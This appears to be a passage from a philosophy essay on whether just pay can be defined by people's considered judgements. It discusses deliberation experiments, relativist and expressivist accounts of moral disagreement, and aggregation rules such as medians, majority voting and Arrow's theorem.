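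An omniscient observer would know whether Y, with X's upbringing, would have worked as hard as X, if there is a fact about this. Suppose Y would have worked exactly as hard. Participants who held back from equalizing pay only because they were uncertain would then pay X and Y more equally, while those who reward effort on principle wouldn't. The two groups would agree before learning this fact and disagree afterwards. Better information can therefore create disagreement as well as remove it, which theorists who expect it to produce agreement tend to overlook.

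### Groups that had to agree

The best-known evidence that discussion can produce agreement comes from experiments that the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer described in *Choosing Justice* (1992). They based the experiments on Rawls's original position. Students in groups of five discussed how a small society should distribute income and had to choose a principle unanimously. Afterward, the experimenters assigned each student at random to an income class and paid them accordingly, so nobody knew during the discussion which principle would benefit them. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

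The students studied four principles. Three imaginary societies, each with equal numbers of poor, middling and rich people, show how these differ.

| Society | Poor | Middling | Rich | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 40 | 24 |
| B | 15 | 18 | 24 | 19 |
| C | 5 | 25 | 60 | 30 |

Someone who wants the highest average income picks C. Someone who wants the lowest income to be as high as possible, which is what Rawls's "difference principle" requires, picks B. Someone who wants the highest average with no income below 10 picks A. The remaining principle limits the gap between rich and poor, and the choice depends on the limit.

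Groups nearly always agreed, and more than three-quarters of them chose to maximise the average above a floor. Hardly any chose the difference principle. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa ran the experiment with students in Poland, who had grown up under a very different economic system, and reported in 1991 that maximising the average above a floor was the favourite there too.

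The students agreed to a striking extent, but the set-up probably helped. They had a short list of options and a financial reason not to hold out, because a group that deadlocked got a random distribution. They were also choosing for themselves under uncertainty, so they may have voted for a floor as insurance rather than because they thought the poor were due one.

The principle that the groups agreed on also leaves the height of the floor open, and the groups that chose a floor set it at different levels. None of the four principles mentions effort, output or luck, so Ben's view about desert wasn't on the list. In the case of X and Y, all three divisions have the same average and respect a floor of 30, so Ana, Ben and Cal could all vote for the winning principle without changing their minds.

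### Opinions before and after discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which puts less pressure on people to agree because they don't have to reach a joint decision. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together for a day or more of moderated discussion with experts on hand, and then repeat the survey.

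Some of these polls have dealt with who pays for what. In one around New Haven, Connecticut, residents of neighbouring towns discussed whether the towns should share revenue from local property taxes and whether to expand an airport. Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues reported in 2010 that discussion changed views about sharing revenue much more than views about the airport. Most people had already made up their minds about the airport but had hardly thought about sharing revenue. This suggests that some people who seem to change their opinion after reflection are forming one for the first time.

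But discussion can change people's opinions without bringing them closer together. In 2007, 362 people from across the European Union met in Brussels to discuss pensions and other subjects in a poll called Tomorrow's Europe. Support for raising the retirement age rose from 26 to 40 per cent, and informed discussion left participants more divided on this question. If the level of support for a proposal is *p*, the chance that one of two randomly chosen participants supports it and the other doesn't is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That chance rose from about 38 per cent before the discussion to 48 per cent afterwards.

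America in One Room, by contrast, suggests that deliberation can reduce disagreement. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing immigration, health care, taxes and other issues. Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues (2021) found that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, while a control group that hadn't deliberated changed much less. Democrats, for instance, became less supportive of some expensive redistributive schemes. But it is unclear whether such shifts reflect changed views about justice. A Democrat who hears that a scheme would cost more than she thought can stop supporting it without changing her view of what poor families are due, and the survey would still record her as having moved towards the Republicans.

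More recent work comes nearer to separating facts from principles. In *Preferences for redistributive justice*, Chanel, Luchini and colleagues (2025) had participants vote on redistribution in an experiment on participatory democracy. The largest group, though not a majority, took a position associated with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which compensates people for their social background and for unavoidable bad luck, but not for low effort or for gambles they chose to take. Learning how earnings were distributed made participants vote for more redistribution, and so did a petition for equality of opportunity. Participants who had done badly were more likely to vote in their own interest, although fairness remained the main concern on average.

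The petition is the more interesting influence, since it gave people a reason to care about something instead of telling them a figure they hadn't known. But everyone heard only one side. If a petition defending people's right to what they earn would have moved votes the other way, the result is evidence about persuasion, and reflecting on both petitions might leave people roughly where they started.

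### Philosophers' judgements

Professional philosophers spend more time than most people examining their moral judgements, which might make those judgements steadier. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015).

In one of their problems, a disease will kill 600 people unless somebody acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to prefer the certain programme when they read that it will save 200, and the gamble when they read that 400 will die under the certain programme, although the two descriptions are equivalent. The researchers also varied the order in which participants read versions of the trolley problem, where a person can stop a runaway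 vehicle from killing five people by causing the death of one.

Wording and order affected the philosophers as much as a comparison group. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or who said they had held a stable view beforehand. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects.

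In a 2012 study, the two researchers had found that the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers later endorsed, just as the order of Ben's three thoughts determined which principle he adopted.

If the order in which people met certain examples explains part of their disagreement, that part doesn't come from a deep difference in values, and suitable conditions might remove it. But taking one's time and considering alternative descriptions, which are the sort of conditions theorists propose, didn't remove the effect in the experiment. They may need longer to work, since the delay was brief. The experiment also included no problems about wages or taxes.

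Philosophers still disagree about distribution after years of reflection. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 44 per cent of the philosophers who answered the question on political philosophy accepted or leaned towards egalitarianism, about 27 per cent communitarianism and about 13 per cent libertarianism. These labels are coarse, and the profession rewards people for defending distinctive positions, which may sustain more disagreement than reflection alone would. But philosophers are more alike in education and social position than the people of 60 countries, which ought to make it easier for them to agree.

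## What "just" means if judgements never converge

Suppose Ana and Ben keep reflecting for the rest of their lives, with full information and nothing at stake, and never agree on whether a 70/30 division between X and Y is just. Ben says it is, and Ana says it isn't. A response-dependent theorist still has to explain what each of them means and whether either is right.

In 2012 the philosopher Andy Egan turned this difficulty into a dilemma for David Lewis's theory, on which something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. According to *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law* (Marques 2019), Egan's dilemma is about who "we" are. If "we" means everybody, there may be no values, because there may be nothing that everybody is disposed to value. If "we" means some smaller group, humans will have one set of values and Martians another, and people who argue about what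 is valuable may not be talking about the same thing.

Lewis anticipated this problem. He wrote that when he calls something a value, he means that all mankind are disposed to value it, or failing that everyone nowadays, or failing that he and his listener, or at least he himself. He called this commitment "relative if need be, but absolute otherwise".

The need has arisen for Ana and Ben. If a division is just only when every respondent judges it just, no division the employer can make is just. If each person's judgement settles only what is just for that person, 70/30 is just for Ben but not for Ana, and both speak the truth. Egan thought this second view must be wrong, because when one person calls something a value and another denies it, "our difference should count as a disagreement".

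### Just-for-Ben and just-for-Ana

Indexical relativists accept that there is more than one property of being just. They hold that "just" works like "I" or "here", which refer to different things when different people use them. When Ben calls a 70/30 split just and Ana denies it, he means that it meets the standards he would hold on reflection, and she means that it fails to meet the ones she would hold.

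Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, imagines telephoning his wife to ask where a tax form is. She is sure that it isn't where she is, so he concludes that it must be where he is. She would say "It isn't here" and he would say "It is here", but they agree completely, because each of them uses "here" for a different place. If "just" worked like this, Ana could tell Ben that what he said was true and add that 70/30 isn't just, but nobody talks about pay that way.

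An indexical relativist can answer that Ana and Ben only seem to disagree. This answer has some appeal for anyone who thinks neither of them is mistaken, because Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* sets out a short argument that no disagreement is faultless. In a faultless disagreement, one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither is mistaken. But if 70/30 is just, Ana believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ben does. So if believing something untrue is a mistake, one of them has made a mistake, and the same reasoning applies to any disagreement. Anyone who thinks neither Ana nor Ben is mistaken therefore has to deny that they disagree or find a fault in the argument.

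Ana and Ben could disagree about what is just if "just" refers to something they share. Two people in different rooms can disagree about whether the cat is "here" if both mean the whole house. But the standards that Ana and Ben share don't settle whether output should affect pay. They might instead share a procedure, if both are trying to say what reflective equilibrium would support. Björnsson, in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk*, doubts that this is enough, since people can differ over what to include in that process and how to revise their views within it.

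Other relativists, including Gilbert Harman and David Wong, tie moral claims to the norms of a community. Sodoma (2021) explains in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that members of the same community can then contradict each other, though members of different communities still can't. This helps where a community has a settled view about pay, but it doesn't help where members are divided, and neither does Walzer's appeal to shared meanings.

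Indexical relativism also gives Ana no reason to go along with Ben. She can grant that 70/30 is just by his standards, much as she might grant that something is legal in France, and keep pressing the employer for an equal split.

### One claim, true for Ben and false for Ana

Egan's solution gives Ana and Ben a single claim to argue about. In *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* (Egan 2021) he presents it as mainly a theory of thought. On this theory, to accept that Vegemite is tasty is to ascribe a property to oneself, such as being disposed to enjoy its taste. Such thoughts are like a map with a "You are here" arrow, which can be right for one reader and wrong for another standing somewhere else.

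When this account is applied to justice, accepting that 70/30 is just means taking oneself to be someone who would judge it just in conditions C. Ben accepts that 70/30 is just and Ana rejects the same thing, and both are right, because he would judge it just in C and she would not.

Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane get a similar result by making truth relative. On Kölbel's version, the proposition that 70/30 is just is true relative to Ben's perspective and false relative to Ana's. People ought to believe only what is true relative to their own perspective, so neither has made a mistake. Yet Ben can't accept what Ana says without changing his mind.

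MacFarlane, who has written mostly about matters such as taste, holds that whether a claim is true depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. Suppose Ben defends 70/30 in January and has adopted Ana's view by June. By MacFarlane's rules, as Egan describes them, Ben was entitled to make his claim in January but has to take it back in June. People do take back old opinions about fair pay, but they usually add that they were wrong at the time, whereas on MacFarlane's account Ben broke no rule in January.

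Dreier argues that none of this explains disagreement. He points out that indexical relativism, the newer relativisms and expressivism (on which moral claims express attitudes) all pair a moral sentence with essentially the same function, which takes a set of standards and returns an ordinary factual claim. For "70/30 is just", the function might return the claim that pay matches output when given Ben's standards, and the claim that both workers get the same when given Ana's. The function has different names and roles in these theories, but it can't by itself show that Ana and Ben disagree.

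In Egan's counterexample, he is in Canberra and thinks that Sydney is nearby, while somebody in Boston thinks that it isn't. Egan accepts and the other person rejects the same self-locating thought, but they don't disagree about anything.

MacFarlane agrees that accepting and rejecting the same proposition isn't enough for disagreement. He adds that the two attitudes can't both be accurate from a single point of view, and that speakers must be ready to defend their assertions when challenged. Dreier replies by imagining a game in which a man with a headache announces that "it is throbby in here", and a woman without one challenges him. He groans and reaches for the ibuprofen, which proves his claim by his own standard. The players could follow all the rules of challenge and defence, but it would make no sense to call this a disagreement, because they both know that he has a headache and she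 doesn't.

Another question is how people should respond when they disagree. Sodoma gives the example of friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. If one gets $43 each and another gets $45, both have reason to check their sums. Ben likewise seems to have some reason to reconsider his view when he learns that a careful person rejects it. On a relativist account, Ana's dissent might alert him to a mistake in working out what his own standards imply, but once he has ruled that out, her dissent is no evidence that he is wrong. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* (2014) raises the related objection that faultless disagreement never rationally requires anyone to revise a belief, and concludes that relativists may not have preserved disagreement at all.

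In *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, Kölbel (2020) finds the case for making correctness depend on the judge much less clear-cut for morality than for beauty.

Suppose, though, that claims about justice can be true relative to some people's standards and false relative to others'. The employer then faces a proposition that is true for Ben and false for Ana. Some division will be just relative to the employer's own standards, but Ana has no more reason to defer to those than to Ben's.

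### Talking as if we were alike

Dan López de Sa offers a different defence of indexical relativism. He suggests that anyone who calls a restaurant good normally assumes that the listener has similar taste. If their tastes are in fact alike and the listener says the restaurant isn't good, one of them must be wrong, which is why we hear a contradiction.

Marques and García-Carpintero (2014), in *Disagreement about Taste*, describe an experiment that seems to fit. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked people about two judges who disagree over an act such as stabbing a passer-by to test a new knife. Participants rated the claim that at least one judge must be wrong, from 1 (fully disagree) to 7 (fully agree). The average rating was about 5.5 when both judges came from the same culture, 4.4 when one belonged to an Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture, and 3.2 when one was an extraterrestrial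 who cared only about increasing the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Marques and García-Carpintero warn that the answers may reflect participants' opinions about moral relativism and be weak evidence of what moral words mean.

Carl Baker objected that ordinary conversation shows no sign of the assumption. If someone says that it wasn't John who infected the computer, a surprised listener can protest, "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that someone infected it." It would be very strange for Ana to answer Ben with "Hey, wait a minute, I had no idea that we had the same standards."

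There is a simpler problem, which is that Ana and Ben have different standards and, after years of argument, know it. If their claims depend on the assumption that they share standards, the claims misfire and should no longer sound contradictory, but they still do. Marques and García-Carpintero found the same with claims about restaurants. They attribute the remaining impression of disagreement to a practical conflict, because people who discuss what is good are also disposed to coordinate what they do. This explanation is even more plausible for pay, since there will be only one division between X and Y, whatever anyone's standards are.

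### Conflicting attitudes

Charles Stevenson had built a theory on conflicts of this kind. He compared a moral dispute to two friends planning an evening, one of whom says "Let's go to the cinema" and the other "No, let's go to the symphony". Neither has said anything false, but they can't both have their way. According to expressivists, Ben expresses support for 70/30 when he calls it just, and Ana expresses opposition when she denies that it is.

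Marques combines this idea with indexical relativism. On her hybrid view, what Ana and Ben literally assert about value may be compatible, because they refer to different standards. But each also conveys an attitude that guides action, and those attitudes conflict.

Conflicting attitudes and disagreement don't reliably occur together. Björnsson describes two people who want to buy the same flat. Each will be disappointed if the owner sells to the other, but neither would object, so it is hard to say what they disagree about. Dreier gives an opposite example, in which two people have headaches and only one dose of painkiller is left. One thinks that people ought to tough it out, and the other thinks that people ought to take the medicine. They disagree even though their plans are fully compatible.

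The word "not" causes more trouble. Someone can think that the employer ought to adopt the 70/30 division, that the employer ought not to, or that either would be fine. If moral claims express plans, as Allan Gibbard holds, there seem to be only two plans to match these three views, one to adopt the division and one to avoid it. Having no plan isn't the same as thinking that either would be fine, because someone who has never thought about pay has no plan and no opinion. An expressivist could simply say that people who think 70/30 optional disagree with those who think it obligatory, but the theory was meant to explain disagreement by conflicting plans, and here no plans conflict. This matters for justice because when people call an arrangement just, they often mean only that nobody has a valid complaint against it.

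Dreier thinks preferences might work better than plans. Being indifferent between two brands of cola is a settled state, unlike being undecided between cola and water, so indifference can serve as the equivalent of thinking that either would be fine. Preferences also have to be coherent. Someone who would rather take the last dumpling than leave it, and would rather be polite than rude, has to change one of these preferences when she realises that taking it is rude. Ana and Ben could then count as disagreeing because neither could add the other's preference to their own without becoming incoherent in this way.

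He offers this only as a suggestion about where to look, and admits that he can't explain why preferences must be coherent. An indexical relativist could also use the idea, so it wouldn't favour expressivism. His deeper worry is that we may recognise disagreements only because we already grasp that some sentences state something true or false for everyone, while others merely reveal the speaker's outlook. If so, relativists and expressivists aren't entitled to rely on the notion of disagreement.

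Even a successful account of this kind would explain why Ana and Ben are at odds without giving either a reason to yield. The friends who can't agree on an evening out can spend it apart, but X and Y can't each have their preferred division.

### Arguing over what to call just

Sodoma prefers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell's account, which they call metalinguistic negotiation. Two colleagues who know the temperature of their office can still argue about whether it is cold. They are arguing about what should count as cold there, and the answer decides whether the heating goes on. Similarly, Ana and Ben may use "just" for different standards, but each argues that the word should be used for their own.

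People in a moral dispute would probably deny that they were arguing about a word. Sodoma replies that speakers can be wrong about how their language works, and that an argument about a word can also be about something important, as when officials dispute whether waterboarding is "torture". Unlike relative truth, her account also gives Ben a reason to listen to Ana, because Ana may have found something wrong with his standards. But Ben can listen, think it over and still prefer his own standards.

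A New York inheritance case, Riggs v. Palmer, shows that it may matter little which of these explanations is right. Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather to inherit from him, and the statute on wills made no explicit exception for murderers. Judge Gray read the statute literally and would have let Palmer inherit. Judge Earl held that the legislators could not have intended a murderer to profit from his crime.

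Marques recounts how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the case against the theory that law is whatever officials accept as law. Dworkin argued that if Gray and Earl had different tests for what the law is, the theory implies they were talking past each other, like two people arguing about "banks" when one means savings banks and the other means riverbanks. A defender of the theory could answer that Gray and Earl had conflicting attitudes, or were negotiating over what to count as law. None of this settled who should get the estate, and Earl's side won because he wrote for the majority.

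### A standard with gaps

All these views are attempts to make sense of Ben's claim as it stands. A theorist could instead accept that the question has no answer and look for questions that have one. On a partial standard, a claim about justice is true if all admissible respondents (the people in S who meet the conditions C) accept it, false if they all reject it, and otherwise indeterminate.

Suppose they include Ana, Ben, Cal and many others who disagree about how much weight to give effort and output. Between them they favour every figure for X from 50 to 70, and none outside that range.

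| Claim | Who accepts it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Paying X 40 is just | Nobody | False |
| Paying X 80 is just | Nobody | False |
| Paying X 70 is just | Ben and some others | Indeterminate |
| Paying X 60 is just | Cal and some others | Indeterminate |
| X should get at least as much as Y | Everybody | True |
| The just figure for X is somewhere from 50 to 70 | Everybody | True |

Paying X less than 50 or more than 70 is determinately unjust, and everything in between is open. This avoids both horns of Egan's dilemma, because there is one standard for everyone and it yields some truths about justice even though people disagree.

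Supervaluationists treat vague words in a similar way. They say a man is definitely short if he counts as short wherever we might reasonably draw the line, and that there is no fact of the matter if he counts as short on some of those lines but not others. The last row of the table shows a well-known oddity of this approach: it is true that one of the figures from 50 to 70 is the just one, but it is not true of any particular figure that it is the just one.

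This result depends partly on the many extra respondents. If S contained only Ana, Ben and Cal, all three would reject 55 for X, Ana because it is too much and the other two because it is too little, so 55 would be determinately unjust even though 50 and 60 are both open. A theorist who wants an unbroken range has to hope that real opinion is spread out, or ask separately whether X gets too little and whether X gets too much.

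Given Kölbel's principle that it is a mistake to believe something untrue, the partial standard also implies that Ana and Ben are both mistaken, because his claim that 70/30 is just and her claim that it isn't are both indeterminate. The theorist relies on Ana's judgement that 70/30 is unjust to make the question indeterminate, but must also tell her that this judgement isn't true. She may reasonably reply that she was talking about what X and Y are due, and that Ben's opinion has no bearing on that.

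How much the standard settles depends on who is admissible. If even one admissible person favours 80 for X, paying X 80 is not determinately unjust. In the 60-country experiment, many participants were libertarians, who would leave a lottery prize entirely with the winner, and many were egalitarians, who would split it equally. If both groups are admissible, neither splitting the prize equally nor leaving the loser with nothing is determinately unjust. If S includes all possible people, perhaps nothing is determinately unjust.

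Still, unlike the other views, the partial standard gives people who share an institution a common basis for complaint. If the employer pays X 40, Ana, Ben and Cal can each say truly that the division is unjust. This might be more useful to governments than to a single employer, because many actual injustices, such as paying women less for the same work, probably fall well outside the range that careful people dispute.

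Inside the range, it gives no guidance. An employer who pays X 70 can't tell Ana that the division is just, or even that it is not unjust, because indeterminate doesn't mean permissible. The employer still has to choose one figure, which requires something more, such as a rule that picks the majority's figure or the median, or a justification that Ana, Ben and Cal could all accept.

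## Combining conflicting judgements by a rule

The employer could ask Ana, Ben and Cal for one figure each and pay X the middle one. Similarly, a response-dependent theorist can drop the basic formula's requirement that every respondent judge a division just, and add an aggregation rule, which turns many people's judgements into one result. A division is then just if and only if, and because, the rule selects it when applied to the respondents' considered judgements. This version can give an answer without anyone changing their mind.

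### Medians and means

The median is the middle figure when we list the figures in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. For Ana, Ben and Cal, both are 60. But suppose there are five respondents, three of whom think like Ana.

| Respondents | Figures for X | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cal | 50, 60, 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Three Anas, Ben and Cal | 50, 50, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 56 |

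X and Y did the same work in both rows, but what X is due falls from 60 in the first row to 50 or 56 in the second, depending on the rule, because the group of people judging has changed. The mean gives 56, which three of the five respondents think is too much for X and two think is too little. It would therefore make a division just even though every respondent judges it unjust.

The statistician Francis Galton preferred the median for cases like this. *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* reports that one of his examples in 1907 was a jury setting damages. His biographer Karl Pearson explains in *Statistical Investigations* that a majority will object to any figure other than the median as too high or too low, while the mean gives cranks power "in proportion to their crankiness". If Ben came to think that X should get all 100 units, the mean for the three judges would rise from 60 to 70,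 but the median would stay at 60.

Ben could shift the mean just as much by pretending to hold this view. That matters to an employer who collects figures, but not to a theorist whose formula refers to what people really judge. The theorist still has to decide whether a sincere extremist should have more influence than a moderate. Under the median, the extremist has no more influence, since the median would be 60 whether Ben's figure was 61 or 100.

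### Majority rule

When there are only two options, say 50/50 and 60/40, majority rule has a good claim to be the right rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives two well-known arguments for it.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to votes. Responding positively means that if a voter switches to an option, the switch never hurts that option and always breaks a tie in its favour.

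The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, applies when each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and their errors are independent. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

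A response-dependent theorist can't use the jury theorem, because it assumes that one answer is right however people vote. She has nothing to check the majority's judgement against, whereas Galton could compare the median guess in an ox-weighing competition with the ox's actual weight. Someone who treats considered judgements as evidence can use the theorem, but has to show that people's judgements about justice are right more often than chance and that people don't all make the same mistakes. If they do worse than chance, adding voters makes the majority less reliable.

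May's theorem doesn't assume an independent fact about what justice requires, so both kinds of theorist can use it. But it applies only to choices between two options, and it supports majority rule only for people who already think that a rule should treat all voters alike and both options alike.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose each judge ranks the three divisions, which the table identifies by X's share.

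| | Most just | Second | Least just |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Ben | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Cal | 60 | 70 | 50 |

Ben ranks 50 above 60, although 60 is closer to the figure he likes best. He might think that if pay isn't going to follow output, it should be equal, because an employer who tries to pay for effort is only guessing.

Ana and Ben rank 50 above 60, Ana and Cal rank 60 above 70, and Ben and Cal rank 70 above 50. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, in which every division loses to another. Condorcet also discovered cycles of this kind.

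The employer could hold two votes, first between two of the divisions and then between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between 50 and 60, then 50 wins it but loses to 70. If it is between 60 and 70, the final winner is 50, and if it is between 50 and 70, the final winner is 60. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result. A committee might accept that, but it would be absurd for what X is due to depend on the order of the votes.

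Cycles may be rare. There are 216 ways for three people to rank three options without ties, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. If every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of people and options grow. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much less likely.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a pattern of rankings, called single-peaked, that rules out cycles. People's rankings are single-peaked if we can place the options along a line so that each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. With the figures in the order 50, 60, 70, Ana's and Cal's rankings fit this pattern, but Ben's doesn't, because his favourite is 70 and he prefers 50 to 60.

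If Ben ranked the divisions 70, 60, 50 instead, then 60 would beat 50 with his vote and Cal's, and beat 70 with Ana's vote and Cal's. Black proved that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked rankings, the median voter's favourite always wins in this way. Everyone whose favourite is at least as high prefers it to any lower figure, and they are a majority. The same reasoning applies in reverse to higher figures. There can't be a cycle among the remaining options either, because in a three-way cycle each option comes last on somebody's list, and a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle one of three options last.

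Discussion might help even if it doesn't produce agreement. Some political scientists think it leads people to see a dispute as being about one thing, such as how much weight output deserves, and so makes their rankings more nearly single-peaked. In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean reported evidence from deliberative polls that fits this idea. Reflection would have to achieve much less here than on Michael Smith's account, since Ana, Ben and Cal could agree on what the dispute is about and still have different favourites.

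But Ben reached his original ranking by comparing the principles behind the divisions as well as the amounts, as people who think carefully about justice often do. He wasn't confused. A theorist who excluded his judgement for not being single-peaked would need a better reason than that it stops majority voting from producing a consistent ranking.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better than majority voting. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he contrasted voting and markets, which combine many people's tastes, with dictatorship and traditional codes, which ideally involve only one will and so no conflict. He then listed conditions that a reasonable way of combining rankings should meet. The versions below are the ones now in general use.

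| Condition | What it requires | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting, limited to suitable single-peaked rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the result | A fixed ranking that ignores everybody |
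| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the result ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two | The Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail | Rule by one person |

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. He was writing about preferences, but the theorem applies equally to rankings of divisions from more to less just.

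The Borda count gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. In the cycle above, all three divisions tie with six points. Now suppose Cal changes his mind about how 50/50 compares with 70/30, so his ranking goes from 60, 70, 50 to 60, 50, 70. The 50/50 division then gets seven points and moves ahead of 60/40, which still has six, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is more just.

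Dropping the requirement of a full ranking doesn't help much either. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if we keep Arrow's other conditions but stop requiring ties to be transitive, we get an oligarchy, a group whose members can each veto any strict ranking. If everyone belongs to the oligarchy, one division counts as more just than another only when all respondents agree. This is close to the partial standard, which leaves the dispute between 50 and 70 open.

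Another way out is to use more information than rankings contain. The judges could grade each division as "just", "tolerable" or "unjust", for example, and the rule could compare the median grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that median grading satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions. If the judges in the cycle give their first, second and third choices those three grades in order, every division has a median grade of "tolerable", so the result is a tie, which is at least coherent. But the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone. If Ana calls unjust what Ben would call a little unfair, we can't compare their grades without knowing how each of them uses the terms.

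The same entry describes two cases in which rankings leave out something that matters morally. In the first, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and we can take a little from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul wants the transfer and Peter doesn't. In the second, Peter is poor and Paul is rich, but the transfer still goes from Peter to Paul, and again only Paul wants it. A rule based only on the pattern of preferences has to treat taking from the rich and taking from the poor alike.

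This is a good reason to aggregate considered judgements rather than preferences. If Paul sets his own interests aside, he may judge that the first transfer is just and the second isn't, and the rule would then have different inputs in the two cases.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Majorities can also go wrong when people vote on reasons. Let P be the claim that greater output merits greater pay, and Q the claim that luck with machines doesn't cancel merit. Suppose all three judges agree that the 70/30 division is just if and only if P and Q are both true.

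| | P | Q | 70/30 is just |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cal | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ana doesn't object to merit that comes from luck, but she doesn't think output is a merit. Cal thinks output is a merit unless it comes from a better machine. Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for 70/30 and a majority also rejects 70/30.

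The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts with several judges, where one majority can hold that there was a valid contract, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant isn't liable. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives a more extreme example. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss. Each worker denies a different one of these claims. Each claim therefore has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers reject the sacrifice.

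If the group follows its majorities on the reasons, it has to make a sacrifice that every member opposes. A response-dependent theorist who applied majority rule to reasons would face the same problem, since she might have to call an arrangement just even though every respondent judges it unjust. She can avoid this by counting only the verdicts, but then the collective standard has no coherent reasons behind it, and people who ask *why* 70/30 is unjust would get no answer that a majority accepts.

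List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority rule. When a group of two or more people judges at least two independent claims and their combination, no rule meets all of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule accepts every combination of individually rational judgements | It works only for groups whose judgements fit a certain pattern |
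| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which judgements | One person, or a few, have special authority |
| Systematicity | The result for each claim depends only on people's judgements about that claim, and in the same way for every claim | Somebody has to decide which claims take priority |
| Completeness | The group accepts each claim or its negation | Many questions stay open |
| Consistency | The group never accepts a claim and its negation | The group contradicts itself |
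| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts | The group can accept the reasons and refuse the conclusion |

The table of Ana, Ben and Cal's votes is nearly enough to prove the theorem for three people. P has two supporters, Q has two, and so does the claim that P and Q aren't both true. Anonymity and systematicity together require equal treatment for claims with equal support, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that P and Q are both true, which implies P, a claim it didn't accept.

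*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that a group never produces this pattern if its members can be lined up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the middle person about everything, so its judgements are as consistent as that person's. Our three judges can't be lined up this way, because their votes on P and Q put Ben between the other two, but their verdicts on 70/30 would put him at one end.

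Giving priority to some claims is often the most practical solution, because the group can vote on P and Q and accept whatever follows. But people may disagree about which claims come first. Ben might start from P and Q, while Cal might be surer that 70/30 is unjust than he is of any principle, and so take that verdict as a reason to doubt P or Q. People seeking reflective equilibrium often reason as Cal does, and a group that always puts principles first rejects that approach.

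The compromise rule instead selects the consistent set of judgements that differs least, in total, from what people think. Ana's set differs from Ben's on two of the three columns and from Cal's on two, for a total of four. Ben's and Cal's sets also score four, and rejecting everything scores five. The rule therefore produces a three-way tie between the sets we started with.

### The moral choice of a rule

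The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that results like Arrow's make the outcomes of voting arbitrary and meaningless. Gerry Mackie points out that not all social choice theorists accept this. The theorems show which conditions no rule can satisfy together, but they don't settle which one to give up, and Arrow himself called his conditions value judgements.

A rule can also give a consistent but terrible answer. Suppose 80 of the 100 adults in a town judge, calmly and with full knowledge of the facts, that the other 20 may not own land because of their ancestry. The 80 gain nothing from the ban and sincerely think it right. The only options are to keep the ban or repeal it, so there is no cycle, and the majority doesn't contradict itself. If majority judgement makes things just, the ban is just.

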